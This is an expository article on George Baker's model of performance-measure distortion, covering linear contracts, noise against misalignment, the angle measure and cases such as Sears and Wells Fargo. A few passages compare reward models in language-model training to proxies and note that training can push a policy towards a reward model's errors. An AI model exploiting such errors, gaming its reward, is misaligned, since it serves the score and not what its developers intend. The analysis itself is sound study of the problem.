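# Baker's measure of distortion: why the direction of a proxy's incentives can matter more than its noise

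## Contracts, performance measures and reward models: the basic terms

In the economics of incentives, distortion is a mismatch between the work that a performance measure rewards and the work that is worth doing. The economist George Baker modeled it formally in 1992 and later expressed it as an angle. Distortion can arise whenever people pay for, or train on, a proxy, which is a quantity that stands in for what they really want. For example, a count of sales may stand in for a company's long-run profit, exam results for an education, or an automatic score for a good answer from an AI system. Before Baker's model, economists had already studied another weakness of proxies at length, noise, which is variation in a proxy for reasons outside the worker's control. A proxy can be very noisy but have almost no distortion, or the reverse.

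Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields, raised productivity by paying for a noisy proxy. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 for each window they fitted. The number of windows is noisy because demand depends on storms and how much people drive, which installers don't control. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the company's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. He found that the same person fitted about 20 percent more windows a day after the switch, allowing for month and year. The total gain was 36 percent, because the new pay also helped Safelite attract and keep faster installers. The journal version, Lazear (2000), *Performance Pay and Productivity*, puts the total at 44 percent. Two other features of the scheme probably mattered too. Safelite guaranteed installers about $11 an hour, which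 limited how much they could lose in a slow month. It also paid nothing for faulty work. Either the installer responsible refitted the windshield unpaid and bought the new glass, or a colleague had to do the job for free and so had reason to complain. Without a rule like this, paying per window would have rewarded rushed work.

Sears, the department-store company, also ran car-repair shops. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996) describes how it paid its mechanics on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. This proxy was close to exact, since each repair was sold at a known price. After an 18-month investigation, the state of California alleged that the shops had charged undercover agents an average of $223 for unnecessary repairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Companies Rethink Sales Incentives in Wake of Sears Case* (1992). Sears denied this, but it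 conceded that its incentives had "created an environment in which mistakes did occur", and it dropped them. It settled the case that September, still denying wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, 1992). If the state was right, better bookkeeping would not have helped, because the shops already recorded needless repairs as accurately as necessary ones, and both counted towards the mechanics' pay.

### The parties and the contract

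Economists describe both companies in the same terms. The *principal* wants something done and pays for it. The *agent* does the work and decides how hard to work, and on what, without the principal seeing. *Value*, V, is what the principal wants more of. Contracts seldom pay for V directly, because a worker's full contribution includes effects on colleagues and effects that appear only years later. Gibbons points out that the parties could enforce a contract on V only if they specified in advance how a court should measure that full contribution. So the principal pays for a *performance measure*, P, which is the proxy.

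The simplest way to do so is a *linear contract*:

pay = S + bP

Here S is a fixed salary and b is the *piece rate*, the pay for each unit of the measure. A high b creates a strong incentive. At Safelite b was about $20 per window, though the guaranteed hourly wage set a minimum on workers' total pay.

The *marginal product* of a kind of effort is the change that one more unit of it causes. Every kind of effort has two marginal products, one for V and one for P, which can differ. Replacing worn brakes raises both a repair shop's takings (P) and its value to the owner (V). Replacing sound brakes raises takings just as much but lowers the shop's value once customers find out. Sears estimated that the scandal cost it about $700,000 a day in lost revenue.

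Effort also tires the agent or takes time that could have gone elsewhere. Economists call this burden the cost of effort and usually assume that it is *convex*, meaning that each further unit of effort adds more to the cost than the one before. If the cost is e²/2, where e is the amount of effort, the first unit adds 0.5 and the second adds 1.5.

Most people dislike uncertain pay. A *risk-averse* agent prefers a sure $1,000 to a coin toss between nothing and $2,000, and the number r measures the strength of this preference. A *risk-neutral* agent (r = 0) cares only about the average, so the two are equally good. The standard model assumes the principal is risk-neutral. The *first-best* is the outcome that would follow if the agent's incentives were based on true value and the agent bore no risk. It is the benchmark for actual contracts.

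### One task: risk against incentives

Suppose the job consists of a single task, and one unit of effort produces one unit of value, so V = e. The principal observes only P = e + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Holmström, in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), and Gibbons both solve this model in three steps. They assume that the noise is normally distributed (bell-shaped) and that the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on wealth.

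Under the contract S + bP, the agent's expected pay is S + be. Take away the cost of effort and a charge for bearing risk, and what remains is the sure sum that the agent would find as good as the job:

S + be − e²/2 − ½rb²σ²

The last term is the cost of risk. It grows with the square of b, because doubling the piece rate doubles every swing in pay and so quadruples the variance.

The agent chooses the effort that maximizes this sum. At the margin, effort adds b to pay and e to the cost of effort, so the agent chooses e = b. Noise does not affect this choice, so for a given piece rate the agent works just as hard under a very noisy measure as under one with no noise.

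The principal, for their part, receives value e and pays out S + be on average. Adding the two parties' positions cancels the salary, which only divides the gains between them, and with e = b the joint surplus is

b − b²/2 − ½rb²σ²

This is largest where 1 − b − rσ²b = 0, and so the best piece rate is

b = 1/(1 + rσ²)

For a general cost function, the term rσ² is multiplied by the function's curvature, which equals 1 here. The faster the marginal cost of effort rises, the less the agent responds to a higher rate, so there is less reason to make the agent bear risk.

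With r = 1, a noiseless measure, a fairly precise one and a very noisy one compare as follows.

| Noise variance σ² | Best piece rate b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If the principal set b = 1 with the noisy measure, the agent would supply one unit of effort, but the effort would reduce the joint surplus by 0.5 and the risk would reduce it by 2. The joint surplus would be −1.5, which is worse than paying a flat salary and getting no effort. Noise reduces the surplus only because the agent dislikes risk. If r were zero, the best piece rate would be 1, whatever the value of σ².

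With a piece rate of 1, the agent keeps all of any extra output, and the principal earns money through a negative salary, in effect a fee for the right to do the job. (With the numbers above, and an agent who could earn nothing elsewhere, the fee would be 0.5.) A tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent and keeps the crop has this kind of contract. A hired hand on a wage has b = 0, and a sharecropper has a b between 0 and 1. Tests of the theory on these arrangements have had mixed results. Gibbons recounts that Higgs compared southern US states in 1910 and found, in a 1973 study, more wage labour and crop sharing where harvests were riskier, as the formula predicts. In 1982, Alston and Higgs found large differences among contracts that risk did not explain.

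The restriction to linear contracts also needs some defence, because James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that other contracts can do better in this model. A contract with a severe penalty for extremely bad results gets arbitrarily close to the first-best, because an agent who works properly will almost never suffer the penalty. Holmström and Paul Milgrom replied in 1987 with a model in which the agent acts repeatedly and can see the results so far. Under their assumptions, a linear contract, which pays a constant rate, is best. Gibbons considers those assumptions quite strong, and finds the model more useful as a warning about what agents do near a threshold. At the food company Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings had grown since the previous year. They delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services. A constant rate removes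 the threshold, since one more sale earns the agent the same amount however many came before.

The one-task model cannot account for Sears. The commission there had little noise, so σ² is close to zero and the formula recommends a piece rate close to 1, which would pay the mechanics nearly all of the profit on every repair. The formula gives this terrible advice because the model sets V = e and P = e + ε, so effort has the same marginal product for the measure as for value. Any effort that raises P must then raise V by the same amount, and the only reason left for weakening the incentive is to protect the agent from risk. Gibbons makes this objection to the whole classic theory, and sees no necessary role for risk aversion in Sears, Heinz and similar cases. A later example is the bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its branch managers hard on sales. Some of them opened accounts that customers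 had not asked for. According to figures Holmström cites, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was much greater.

### Several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a job has several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. If the tasks do not compete for the agent's time and their noise is unrelated, the one-task formula still holds for each separately. But tasks usually compete, so a school that pays teachers for test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less of the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests leave out. The best contract can then be a flat wage, even with a risk-neutral agent. The proof uses a building contractor who will do some work without incentive pay and whose unmeasured care is essential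 to the job. Any reward for the measured part, such as finishing on time, draws all of the contractor's attention away from the rest. Baker's 1992 model deals with a single measure that rewards effort at the wrong moments.

### The terms from machine learning

A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning is in a similar position to the principal. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Given a prompt (the text that a user sends), the model assigns a probability to every possible reply. These probabilities, taken over all prompts, are its *policy*. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters, the many numbers used to compute these probabilities.

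People cannot read and score every output that training generates, so developers often use a second model, the *reward model*, to do the scoring. They typically fit it to a limited set of human judgments, after which it can assign a number to any output for any prompt. That number is the proxy, the counterpart of P.

The counterpart of V is the *ground-truth reward*, the score that would express the behaviour the developer intends. For most tasks worth training on, nobody has this score; a developer who had it would train on it directly. Researchers usually measure a reward model's errors against a stronger grader instead, so the grader's own mistakes affect the measurement.

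Training compares outputs with one another instead of using their raw scores. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four replies to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. If we use their average, 3, to estimate the policy's average, the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and +3.

The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a very small change of the parameters raises the average reward fastest. Training estimates it from sampled outputs, each of which contributes in proportion to its advantage. In the example, the fourth reply contributes a change that would make it more probable, the first two contribute changes that would make them less probable, and the third contributes nothing. Because the update depends on the rewards only through the advantages, a reward model that added ten points to every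 reply to this prompt would produce the same update.

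## Baker's 1992 model: paying for a measure when the agent knows more

A mechanic at Sears could see whether a car's brakes were worn, while the company saw only the shop's takings. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, modeled this kind of difference in knowledge. His model has a single performance measure and a risk-neutral agent, so it leaves out risk aversion, which was the only reason for weak incentives in the one-task model. Autor (2003), in the MIT lecture notes *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, presents Baker's model as the formal version of a complaint Steven Kerr made in a 1975 management article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Economists at the time had no model that could express Kerr's idea.

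### The order of events

The principal and the agent first sign a contract, pay = S + bP. Neither yet knows the *state of the world*, meaning all the circumstances that affect what effort will achieve, but both know how likely each state is. The agent alone then learns the state and chooses how hard to work. Finally, both sides see P, and the principal pays.

V_e is the marginal product of effort in terms of value, and P_e is its marginal product in terms of the measure. Both vary with the state. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describe the states as days. On some days hard work raises both value and the measure. On others it raises value but hardly moves the measure, and on others still a little work moves the measure a lot but adds almost no value.

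The agent's knowledge is the assumption that carries the result. An agent who could not tell the days apart would work equally hard on all of them, and the principal could set one piece rate to get the right amount. An informed agent works hardest on the days when effort raises P most. The principal would like the agent to use this knowledge, since effort should go where it is worth most, but the contract pays for using it on P. Using private knowledge about a measure in this way, at the expense of value, is *gaming*. (Training can push a policy towards a reward model's errors in much the same way.)

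### Deriving the piece rate

Let C(e) be the agent's cost of effort and C′(e) the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. In any given state, one more unit of effort adds bP_e to the agent's pay. The agent therefore keeps working up to the point where

bP_e = C′(e)

V_e does not appear in this condition, so the agent ignores value except where it happens to move with the measure.

The principal sets the salary so that the job is just worth taking on average. As in the one-task model, the salary only divides the gains, so the principal chooses the b that maximizes average value minus average cost. A slightly higher b raises effort in every state. Each extra unit of effort adds V_e to value and C′(e) = bP_e to cost, so the net gain is V_e − bP_e, which is positive in some states and negative in others. At the best b, the gains and losses from raising b slightly cancel out.

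Suppose that the cost is e²/2 and that the measure rises in proportion to effort. Then e = bP_e, so a small increase in b raises effort by P_e times that increase. Writing E for the average over all states, the gains and losses cancel when

E[(V_e − bP_e)P_e] = 0

and so the best piece rate is

b* = E[V_e P_e] / E[P_e²]

The formula is the slope of a regression of V_e on P_e through the origin. For other cost functions it is an approximation, because effort then responds to pay more in some states than in others for reasons other than P_e, and the states where it responds more should get more weight.

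The units of P are arbitrary, so we can choose them to make the average of P_e equal to the average of V_e, and call both averages 1. The formula becomes

b* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1) / (σ_P² + 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two marginal products across states, and σ_V and σ_P are their standard deviations. None of these describes noise in V or P themselves. A large σ_V means the value of effort varies a lot from state to state, so there is much to gain if the agent uses private knowledge well. A large σ_P means the reward for effort varies a lot.

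The first-best requires V_e = C′(e) in every state. The agent works until bP_e = C′(e), so a contract achieves the first-best only if bP_e = V_e in every state. After scaling, that means b = 1 and P_e = V_e in every state.

P does not have to equal V. A measure that always overstated value by $1,000 would do no harm, because the principal could lower the salary to match. Nor would random variation that effort cannot influence, because the agent is risk-neutral. But P can track V closely and still give bad incentives. A regional manager's sales and contribution to profit may both follow the local economy, giving a correlation near 1 in past figures. The manager cannot change the economy, though, and the figures do not show whether the work that raises sales also raises profit. In Gibbons's summary, the quality of a measure depends on the correlation between the marginal products.

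Even a correlation of 1 between the marginal products does not guarantee the first-best surplus. Suppose V_e is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, and P_e is 0.5 when V_e is 0.9 and 1.5 when V_e is 1.1. The agent works harder at the right times, but puts in three times as much effort when the principal would like only about a fifth more. The best piece rate is 0.84, which yields 87 percent of the first-best surplus.

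Baker, Gibbons and Murphy use a special case in which effort is always worth the same (σ_V = 0), so that all the agent's knowledge is about the measure. The formula shrinks to

b* = 1 / (1 + σ_P²)

This has the same form as 1/(1 + rσ²) in the one-task model, with the variance of P_e in place of risk aversion times noise. The same expression gives the fraction of the first-best surplus that the best contract achieves. If P_e is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, its variance is 2/3, so the best piece rate is 0.6 and the contract achieves 60 percent of the first-best surplus. A piece rate of 1 would achieve only a third, because the agent would do nothing on some days and twice the right amount on others. Since the cost of effort is convex, this uneven work costs the agent more than steady work with the same average, and the principal has to compensate the agent through the salary.

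### An example with a correlation of −1

Baker's own example has two equally likely states. One more unit of effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure in the high-value state, and 5 to value and 10 to the measure in the low-value state. The marginal products of effort for value and for the measure both average 7.5, but their correlation is −1, so the contract pays most for effort when effort is worth least.

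E[V_e P_e] is 50 and E[P_e²] is (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5, so b* = 0.8. With a cost of e²/2, this contract and some alternatives compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Effort, high-value day | Effort, low-value day | Average value | Average cost | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 10 | 5 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| b = 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| b = 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
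| b = 1, agent cannot tell the days apart | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 28.125 | 28.125 |

The best contract on P yields 20/31.25, or 0.64, of the first-best surplus. This ratio is the square of a cosine, which connects it to the angle measure. The 36 percent loss occurs even if the measure has no noise, and even though nobody minds risk.

Paying for P is worthwhile even when the correlation is −1, because the agent would do nothing if b were zero or negative. The piece rate steers effort badly between the days, but it does get the agent to work. The first units of effort are well worth having on both kinds of day, because they cost almost nothing and add 10 or 5 to value.

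At b = 0.8, the last unit of effort on a high-value day costs 4 and is worth 10, a net gain of 6. On a low-value day it costs 8 and is worth 5, a net loss of 3. A small increase in b would raise effort twice as much on low-value days as on high-value ones, so the gain and the loss would cancel. Raising b above 0.8 loses more on low-value days than it gains on high-value ones, and at b = 1.6 the surplus has fallen to zero.

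Autor writes that b stays positive as long as effort has a positive marginal product on average. That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose V_e is −2 and P_e is 10 on half of days, and V_e is 5 and P_e is 1 on the other half. The average marginal product is 1.5, but with any positive piece rate the agent works so much harder on the harmful days that a flat salary is better. If effort never destroys value and never lowers the measure, as in Baker's example, the best piece rate cannot be negative.

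The example also depends on the agent being unable to quit after learning the state. If the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, the principal would set S at −20. After the cost of effort, the agent would then gain 12 on a low-value day and lose 12 on a high-value day. An agent who could quit would therefore do so on high-value days, when the principal most needs the work.

### If the principal can see effort

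Suppose now that the principal can see how hard the agent works, but still not which kind of day it is. The right amount of effort depends on the day, so paying for effort doesn't solve the problem as it would in the one-task model. A principal who paid for effort alone would do best to ask for 7.5 units every day, which gives a surplus of 28.125.

A contract with two piece rates can do better:

pay = S + b1·E[P|e] + b2·(P − E[P|e])

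E[P|e] is the average value of the measure given the effort that the principal sees, which is 7.5e in this example. The first rate, b1, sets how hard the agent works on average. The second, b2, applies to the difference between the actual measure and this average, which gives the agent a reason to vary effort with the state. The best rates are b1 = E[V_e]/E[P_e] and b2 = ρσ_V/σ_P. The σ's need no scaling if the two averages are equal. Both rates come from the same regression as before, now with an intercept.

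In Baker's example, b1 = 1 and b2 = −1. One more unit of effort adds 7.5 − (5 − 7.5) = 10 to pay on a high-value day and 7.5 − (10 − 7.5) = 5 on a low-value day. It adds the same amounts to value, so the agent chooses 10 units of effort on high-value days and 5 on low-value days, and the surplus is the full 31.25.

The negative rate works because the principal sees effort as well as the measure, P. If P is higher than usual for the effort that went in, it must be a low-value day, and the contract should discourage further work. V_e and P_e always add up to 15 here, so V = 15e − P, and the principal can work out value and pay for it. With a correlation between −1 and 1, P gives less information about value and some loss remains. If the correlation is zero, so is b2, and the principal pays for effort alone. If the principal could not see effort, a negative rate on P would only encourage the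 agent to do less.

### Mechanics, scientists and salespeople

For the Sears commission, suppose that each unit of effort a mechanic puts into selling brake repairs adds 10 to takings, whatever the state of the brakes. That effort is worth 10 to the company if the brakes are worn, but costs it 4 in lost reputation if they are sound. Half of the cars have worn brakes. Baker's formula then gives a best piece rate of 0.3, compared with 1 from the one-task formula for a noiseless measure. At a rate of 1, the mechanic would push repairs equally hard on every customer, and the average surplus would be −20.

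The best commission rate brings in only 4.5, compared with a first-best of 25. Takings rise by the same amount whether or not the brakes are sound, so the commission gives the mechanic no reason to use what they know about the brakes. If three cars in four had sound brakes, the best contract would be a flat salary.

Baker's example of gaming is a scientist whose employer pays for each patent. The scientist knows better than the employer which ideas would be quick to patent and which might lead to a valuable product. Being paid per patent encourages the scientist to pursue the quick ones, and the employer cannot tell from the number of patents which kind the scientist has worked on.

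China ran something close to this experiment when it required state-owned companies to reward employees for patented inventions. A study of 1,742 inventors at 216 listed firms found that the rewards generally increased the number of patents, but much of the increase came from less inventive ones (Nanyang Technological University [NTU], 2026). This fits Baker's account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which inventors filed patents on weak ideas they already had and would otherwise not have patented.

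Baker's second application, commission on sales revenue, uses two firms to show that the same measure can distort incentives at one firm but not at another. Suppose firm A earns a 40 percent margin on everything it sells. A unit of a salesperson's effort brings in 10 of revenue on some days and 5 on others, adding 4 or 2 to profit. Because profit is always the same fraction of revenue, a commission of 0.4 achieves the first-best.

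In firm B, a unit of effort adds the same revenue, 10 on some days and 5 on others. But the goods that sell easily have a margin of 20 percent and the others 80 percent, so it adds 2 to profit when it adds 10 to revenue, and 4 when it adds 5. The salesperson knows which goods a customer is likely to buy. The best commission is now 0.32, and firm B gets only 64 percent of the surplus it could have had. Both firms record revenue equally well, and an accountant could not tell from the revenue figures alone which firm had the problem.

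Salespeople also know things about timing. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software vendor whose commission rate rose as sales mounted. Its salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, which cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. In a related case that Autor takes from Paul Oyer's research, the competing computer companies Tandem and Stratus ended their financial years in different quarters, yet each had a jump in sales at the end of its own year. A business cycle would have affected both at once. Part of the problem in cases like these comes from rewards that are not linear, as with the bonuses at Heinz. A constant commission rate would probably have reduced the loss, but Baker's point is that some loss may remain even then.

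Public programmes can have the same problem. Gibbons describes the Job Training Partnership Act, under which the US government paid the operators of training schemes according to how much participants worked and earned afterwards. The operators had reason to enrol people who would have found good jobs anyway. Michael Cragg compared US states and found more of this selection where incentives were stronger, but also better results for the people enrolled, given their characteristics. A positive piece rate can produce both effects, as in the two-state example, so evidence of gaming is not enough to show that the government should have paid operators a flat sum.

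The third application is relative performance pay, in which a manager earns more for doing better than others. In the classic theory, comparison reduces noise. If a recession hits every firm in an industry, the contract can subtract part of the competitors' average result, so that managers do not bear a risk they cannot control. Gibbons and Murphy, using pay data from 1,000 American firms, found that chief executives' pay depended on how their firm's shares performed relative to the market.

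In Baker's terms, subtracting something the manager cannot influence from a performance measure leaves P_e unchanged, so it reduces noise but not distortion. But managers can often influence the comparison, and then relative pay can make distortion worse even as it removes noise. Sabotaging a colleague raises a manager's relative performance and lowers value, while helping one does the reverse. Gibbons adds that managers may choose to be compared with a group they can beat, even if another line of business would bring higher returns.

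### If the agent knows no more than the principal

Without private information, the conflict in Baker's model disappears. Suppose that neither side can tell a high-value day from a low-value one. The agent then responds to the average P_e, which is 7.5, and with b = 1 chooses 7.5 units of effort every day, the best anyone could do with so little information. The surplus of 28.125 is below the full-information first-best of 31.25 because of the missing information, not the measure.

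It is well above the 20 that the principal gets from an informed agent, so here the agent's knowledge makes the principal worse off. This matters for whether to delegate decisions at all, because the usual argument for delegation is that people close to the work know more. Bushman, Indjejikian and Penno (2000), in *Private Predecision Information, Performance Measure Congruity, and the Value of Delegation*, analysed this choice with linear contracts and found that gaming can outweigh the benefits of delegation. In firm A, by contrast, the salesperson's knowledge only benefits the owner, because commission leads the salesperson to use it as the owner would.

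The conflict also disappears if both sides can see the state and write it into the contract. In Baker's example, the principal would then offer a piece rate of 2 on high-value days and 0.5 on low-value days, and the agent would choose the first-best effort on both.

A supervisor may be able to tell afterwards what kind of day it was, even if no court could. Baker and colleagues therefore study firms that promise to adjust the bonus by judgment. Only the firm's reputation backs this promise, and the firm may prefer to break it if the adjustment calls for a very large payment, so it cannot credibly promise to correct every distortion. Baker and colleagues find that a firm may do best to fix part of the piece rate in the contract and leave part to judgment, which makes the discretionary payment smaller and the firm less tempted to withhold it.

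Another remedy is to keep the agent uncertain about what will be rewarded. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this in 1830 for civil service examinations, where candidates who did not know the questions would have to study everything. *U.S. News* did the opposite by publishing the weights in its law school rankings. Some schools then cut their full-time places to raise their median test score, and others created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

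Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled agents who have two tasks and differ in which one they find easier. Each agent knows which type he is. The principal cannot get both types to work on both tasks under any published linear scheme, even by offering a choice of contracts. If the principal instead commits to picking one of two pay formulas at random after the agent has acted, a risk-averse agent will spread effort across the tasks as insurance.

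The principal has to compensate the agent for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract is always better if the agent has no private information or is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. The remedy therefore would not help the principal in Baker's model, where a risk-neutral agent would respond to the average of the two piece rates and continue gaming as before.

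The version of the model with one kind of effort depends on the agent's private knowledge. When there are several kinds, and the principal cannot see how the agent divides time among them, the same loss can arise even if both sides know every marginal product. Suppose each unit of effort on one task adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure, while each unit on another adds 5 to value and 10 to the measure. Effort of e on either task costs the agent e²/2. The agent puts twice as much effort into the less valuable task, the best piece rate is again 0.8, and the principal again gets 64 percent of the first-best surplus.

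## Distortion as an angle, and how its cost compares with that of noise

For an agent with several tasks, one arrow can represent what the principal values and another what the measure rewards. Baker's later measure of distortion is the angle between them. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie published the underlying model in 1994. It combines the risk-averse agent and linear contract of the one-task model with Holmstrom and Milgrom's multiple tasks. Baker applied it to the choice of performance measures in *The Use of Performance Measures in Incentive Contracting* (2000) and developed it further in a longer paper in 2002. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the principal's loss splits into one factor that depends only on the angle and another that depends on noise.

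### The model with several tasks

Take a support engineer at a software company who answers customers' questions (task 1) and writes guides that save later customers from having to ask (task 2). Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the effort that goes into each. Value and the performance measure are

V = d·a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂

P = y·a + ε = y₁a₁ + y₂a₂ + ε

The list d gives the marginal product of each of the two kinds of effort for value, and y gives the same for the measure. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². The engineer's cost of effort is ½a·a, or ½(a₁² + a₂²), so the tasks are equally hard and effort on one doesn't make the other harder. Adding more tasks only makes the lists longer.

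Under the usual contract, pay is S + bP, so one more unit of effort on task 1 adds by₁ to pay and a₁ to the cost of effort. The engineer therefore chooses a₁ = by₁ and likewise a₂ = by₂, or a = by in vector form. The piece rate b determines how much work the engineer does, while the split between tasks depends only on y.

Writing |y|² for y·y, the squared length of the arrow y, the joint surplus after the costs of effort and risk is

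b(d·y) − ½b²|y|² − ½rb²σ²

This is largest when

b = d·y / (|y|² + rσ²)

and the surplus is then ½(d·y)² / (|y|² + rσ²). In the first-best the engineer would choose a = d, for a surplus of ½|d|². The angle β between the two arrows satisfies cos β = d·y / (|d||y|), so we can write the result as

surplus = first-best × cos²β × 1/(1 + rσ²/|y|²)

Budde calls the first of these factors a measure of congruity and the second a measure of risk. Each lies between 0 and 1.

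### Why the loss depends on the angle

Leaving risk aside, the surplus from any effort a equals ½|d|² − ½|a − d|². The loss compared with the first-best is therefore half the squared distance between the engineer's effort a and the company's preferred effort d. The engineer's effort always lies on the straight line through the origin and y, and the company's piece rate sets only how far along that line it is. The company's best choice is the point on the line nearest to d, which is |d| sin β away from d. The company therefore loses a fraction sin²β of the first-best surplus and keeps cos²β.

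The company loses little of the surplus when the angle is small. The loss is 3 percent at 10 degrees, 25 percent at 30, 50 percent at 45 and 75 percent at 60. At 90 degrees the measure is useless and the best piece rate is zero. Beyond 90 degrees the formula gives a negative rate, which would pay the engineer to lower the measure. This makes sense only if effort can be negative, which the algebra allows but is impossible in most jobs.

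The principal's 64 percent in the two-state example is the same squared cosine, with states of the world in place of tasks. There d = (10, 5) and y = (5, 10), so cos β = 100/125 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. For states that are not equally likely, we replace the sums with averages:

cos²β = E[V_e P_e]² / (E[V_e²] E[P_e²])

The correlation between the marginal products in that example was −1, but the cosine is well above zero because it also depends on their averages, while the correlation depends only on how they vary around those averages. This is why paying for a measure can still be worthwhile even if it responds most to effort when effort is least valuable.

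### Why the scale of the measure drops out

If the company recorded P in cents instead of dollars, y and σ would both become 100 times as large. The best piece rate would fall to a hundredth of its former value, and the engineer's effort and pay would stay the same. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the best piece rate for an agent who does not mind risk as (|d|/|y|) cos β. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale, and the cosine lowers the piece rate as the angle β between d and y grows.

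A lower piece rate limits the damage from distortion but cannot turn the engineer's effort towards d, because b multiplies both entries of y by the same number. (When a developer trains a policy, the size of the update has a similar role to b.)

Scale does matter if it changes relative to the noise. If a measure responds twice as strongly to effort and σ² stays the same, the company can halve the piece rate and get the same work, and the variance in the engineer's pay falls to a quarter. The risk factor therefore depends on |y|²/σ², which economists call the signal-to-noise ratio.

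Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) point out in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that, with the angle and the noise held fixed, the best piece rate b first rises and then falls as |y| grows, peaking at |y|² = rσ². Noise makes a high rate too risky when |y| is below the peak, while a low rate is enough to get the work done when |y| is above it. A small piece rate in a real contract could therefore mean that the measure is noisy, distorted or just expressed in large numbers.

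### An exact count against a noisy rating

Suppose the engineer's two tasks are equally valuable, so d = (1, 1). The first-best is one unit of effort on each, with a surplus of 1. The company can base pay on the number of questions answered, which it counts exactly, or on a supervisor's rating. The count leaves out work on the guides, so y = (1, 0) and the angle is 45 degrees. The rating weights the tasks equally, so y = (1, 1) and the angle is zero, but it also varies with the supervisor's mood. Let rσ² = 2 for a single rating.

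| Measure | Best piece rate | Effort on questions, guides | Value | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One rating | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average of ten ratings | 0.91 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Average of ten counts | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With one reading, each measure loses half of the first-best surplus. The count loses it because nobody writes guides, and the rating loses it because the company has to keep the piece rate low and still compensate the engineer for risk. Averaging ten independent ratings divides the variance by ten and raises the surplus to 0.91 of the first-best level, but counting the questions ten times doesn't raise it at all.

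This is the main sense in which direction matters more than noise. More data of the same kind can make noise as small as one likes if the errors are independent, but often they are not. If half of the variance came from a prejudice that affected every rating alike, ten ratings would raise the surplus only to 0.65, and no number of ratings would raise it above two thirds.

Some principals also cannot wait for more readings. A company can average a salesperson's results over hundreds of deals, while a chief executive produces only one set of accounts a year. With a single reading and a risk-averse agent, noise can easily reduce the surplus more than distortion does. If rσ² were 6 instead of 2, one rating would yield a surplus of 0.25, and the company would do better to pay on the exact count, even though the count ignores half the job. With ten independent ratings, the surplus would be 0.77,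 and the company would do better to pay on the ratings.

Gibbons sums up the lesson of Baker's model as "alignment is more important than noise". But Gibbons's version assumes a risk-neutral agent, so noise has no cost. That assumption is reasonable for contracts between large firms, which are Gibbons's main subject, but less so for a mechanic with a mortgage. The general model supports the narrower claim that distortion caps the surplus from a measure at cos²β, and that greater precision cannot raise this cap.

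Correcting distortion instead requires a measure that points in another direction. Suppose the company keeps its exact count of questions and adds a noisy index of how useful the guides are, with y = (0, 1) and rσ² = 1. The best piece rates are 1 on the count and 0.5 on the index, and the surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proves that a principal with at least as many measures as tasks can combine them to steer the agent towards the first-best division of effort, provided the measures point in different enough directions. He also finds that when the agent is risk-averse, it is seldom best to achieve that division fully. In this example, equal piece rates would get equal effort on both tasks, as in the first-best, but the surplus would be only 0.67. The company does better if it lets the engineer neglect the guides somewhat,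 because paying for them is risky.

The angle also determines the loss in a contract where the agent does not mind risk but has no money. In Thiele (2007), *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, the agent receives a bonus if a yes-or-no signal turns out well, and pay can never be negative. The principal therefore cannot charge a fee for the job, as in the one-task model, and has to leave the agent some of the gains. The principal's maximum profit is ½cos²β times the first-best surplus. Even a perfectly aligned signal would give the principal only half of that surplus, and distortion multiplies this half by cos²β, as before.

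### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

If risk were the main limit on incentives, pay should depend less on performance where results are more uncertain. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the studies that had tested this. Of eleven on executives, three found weaker incentives in riskier firms, three found stronger ones and five found no significant relationship.

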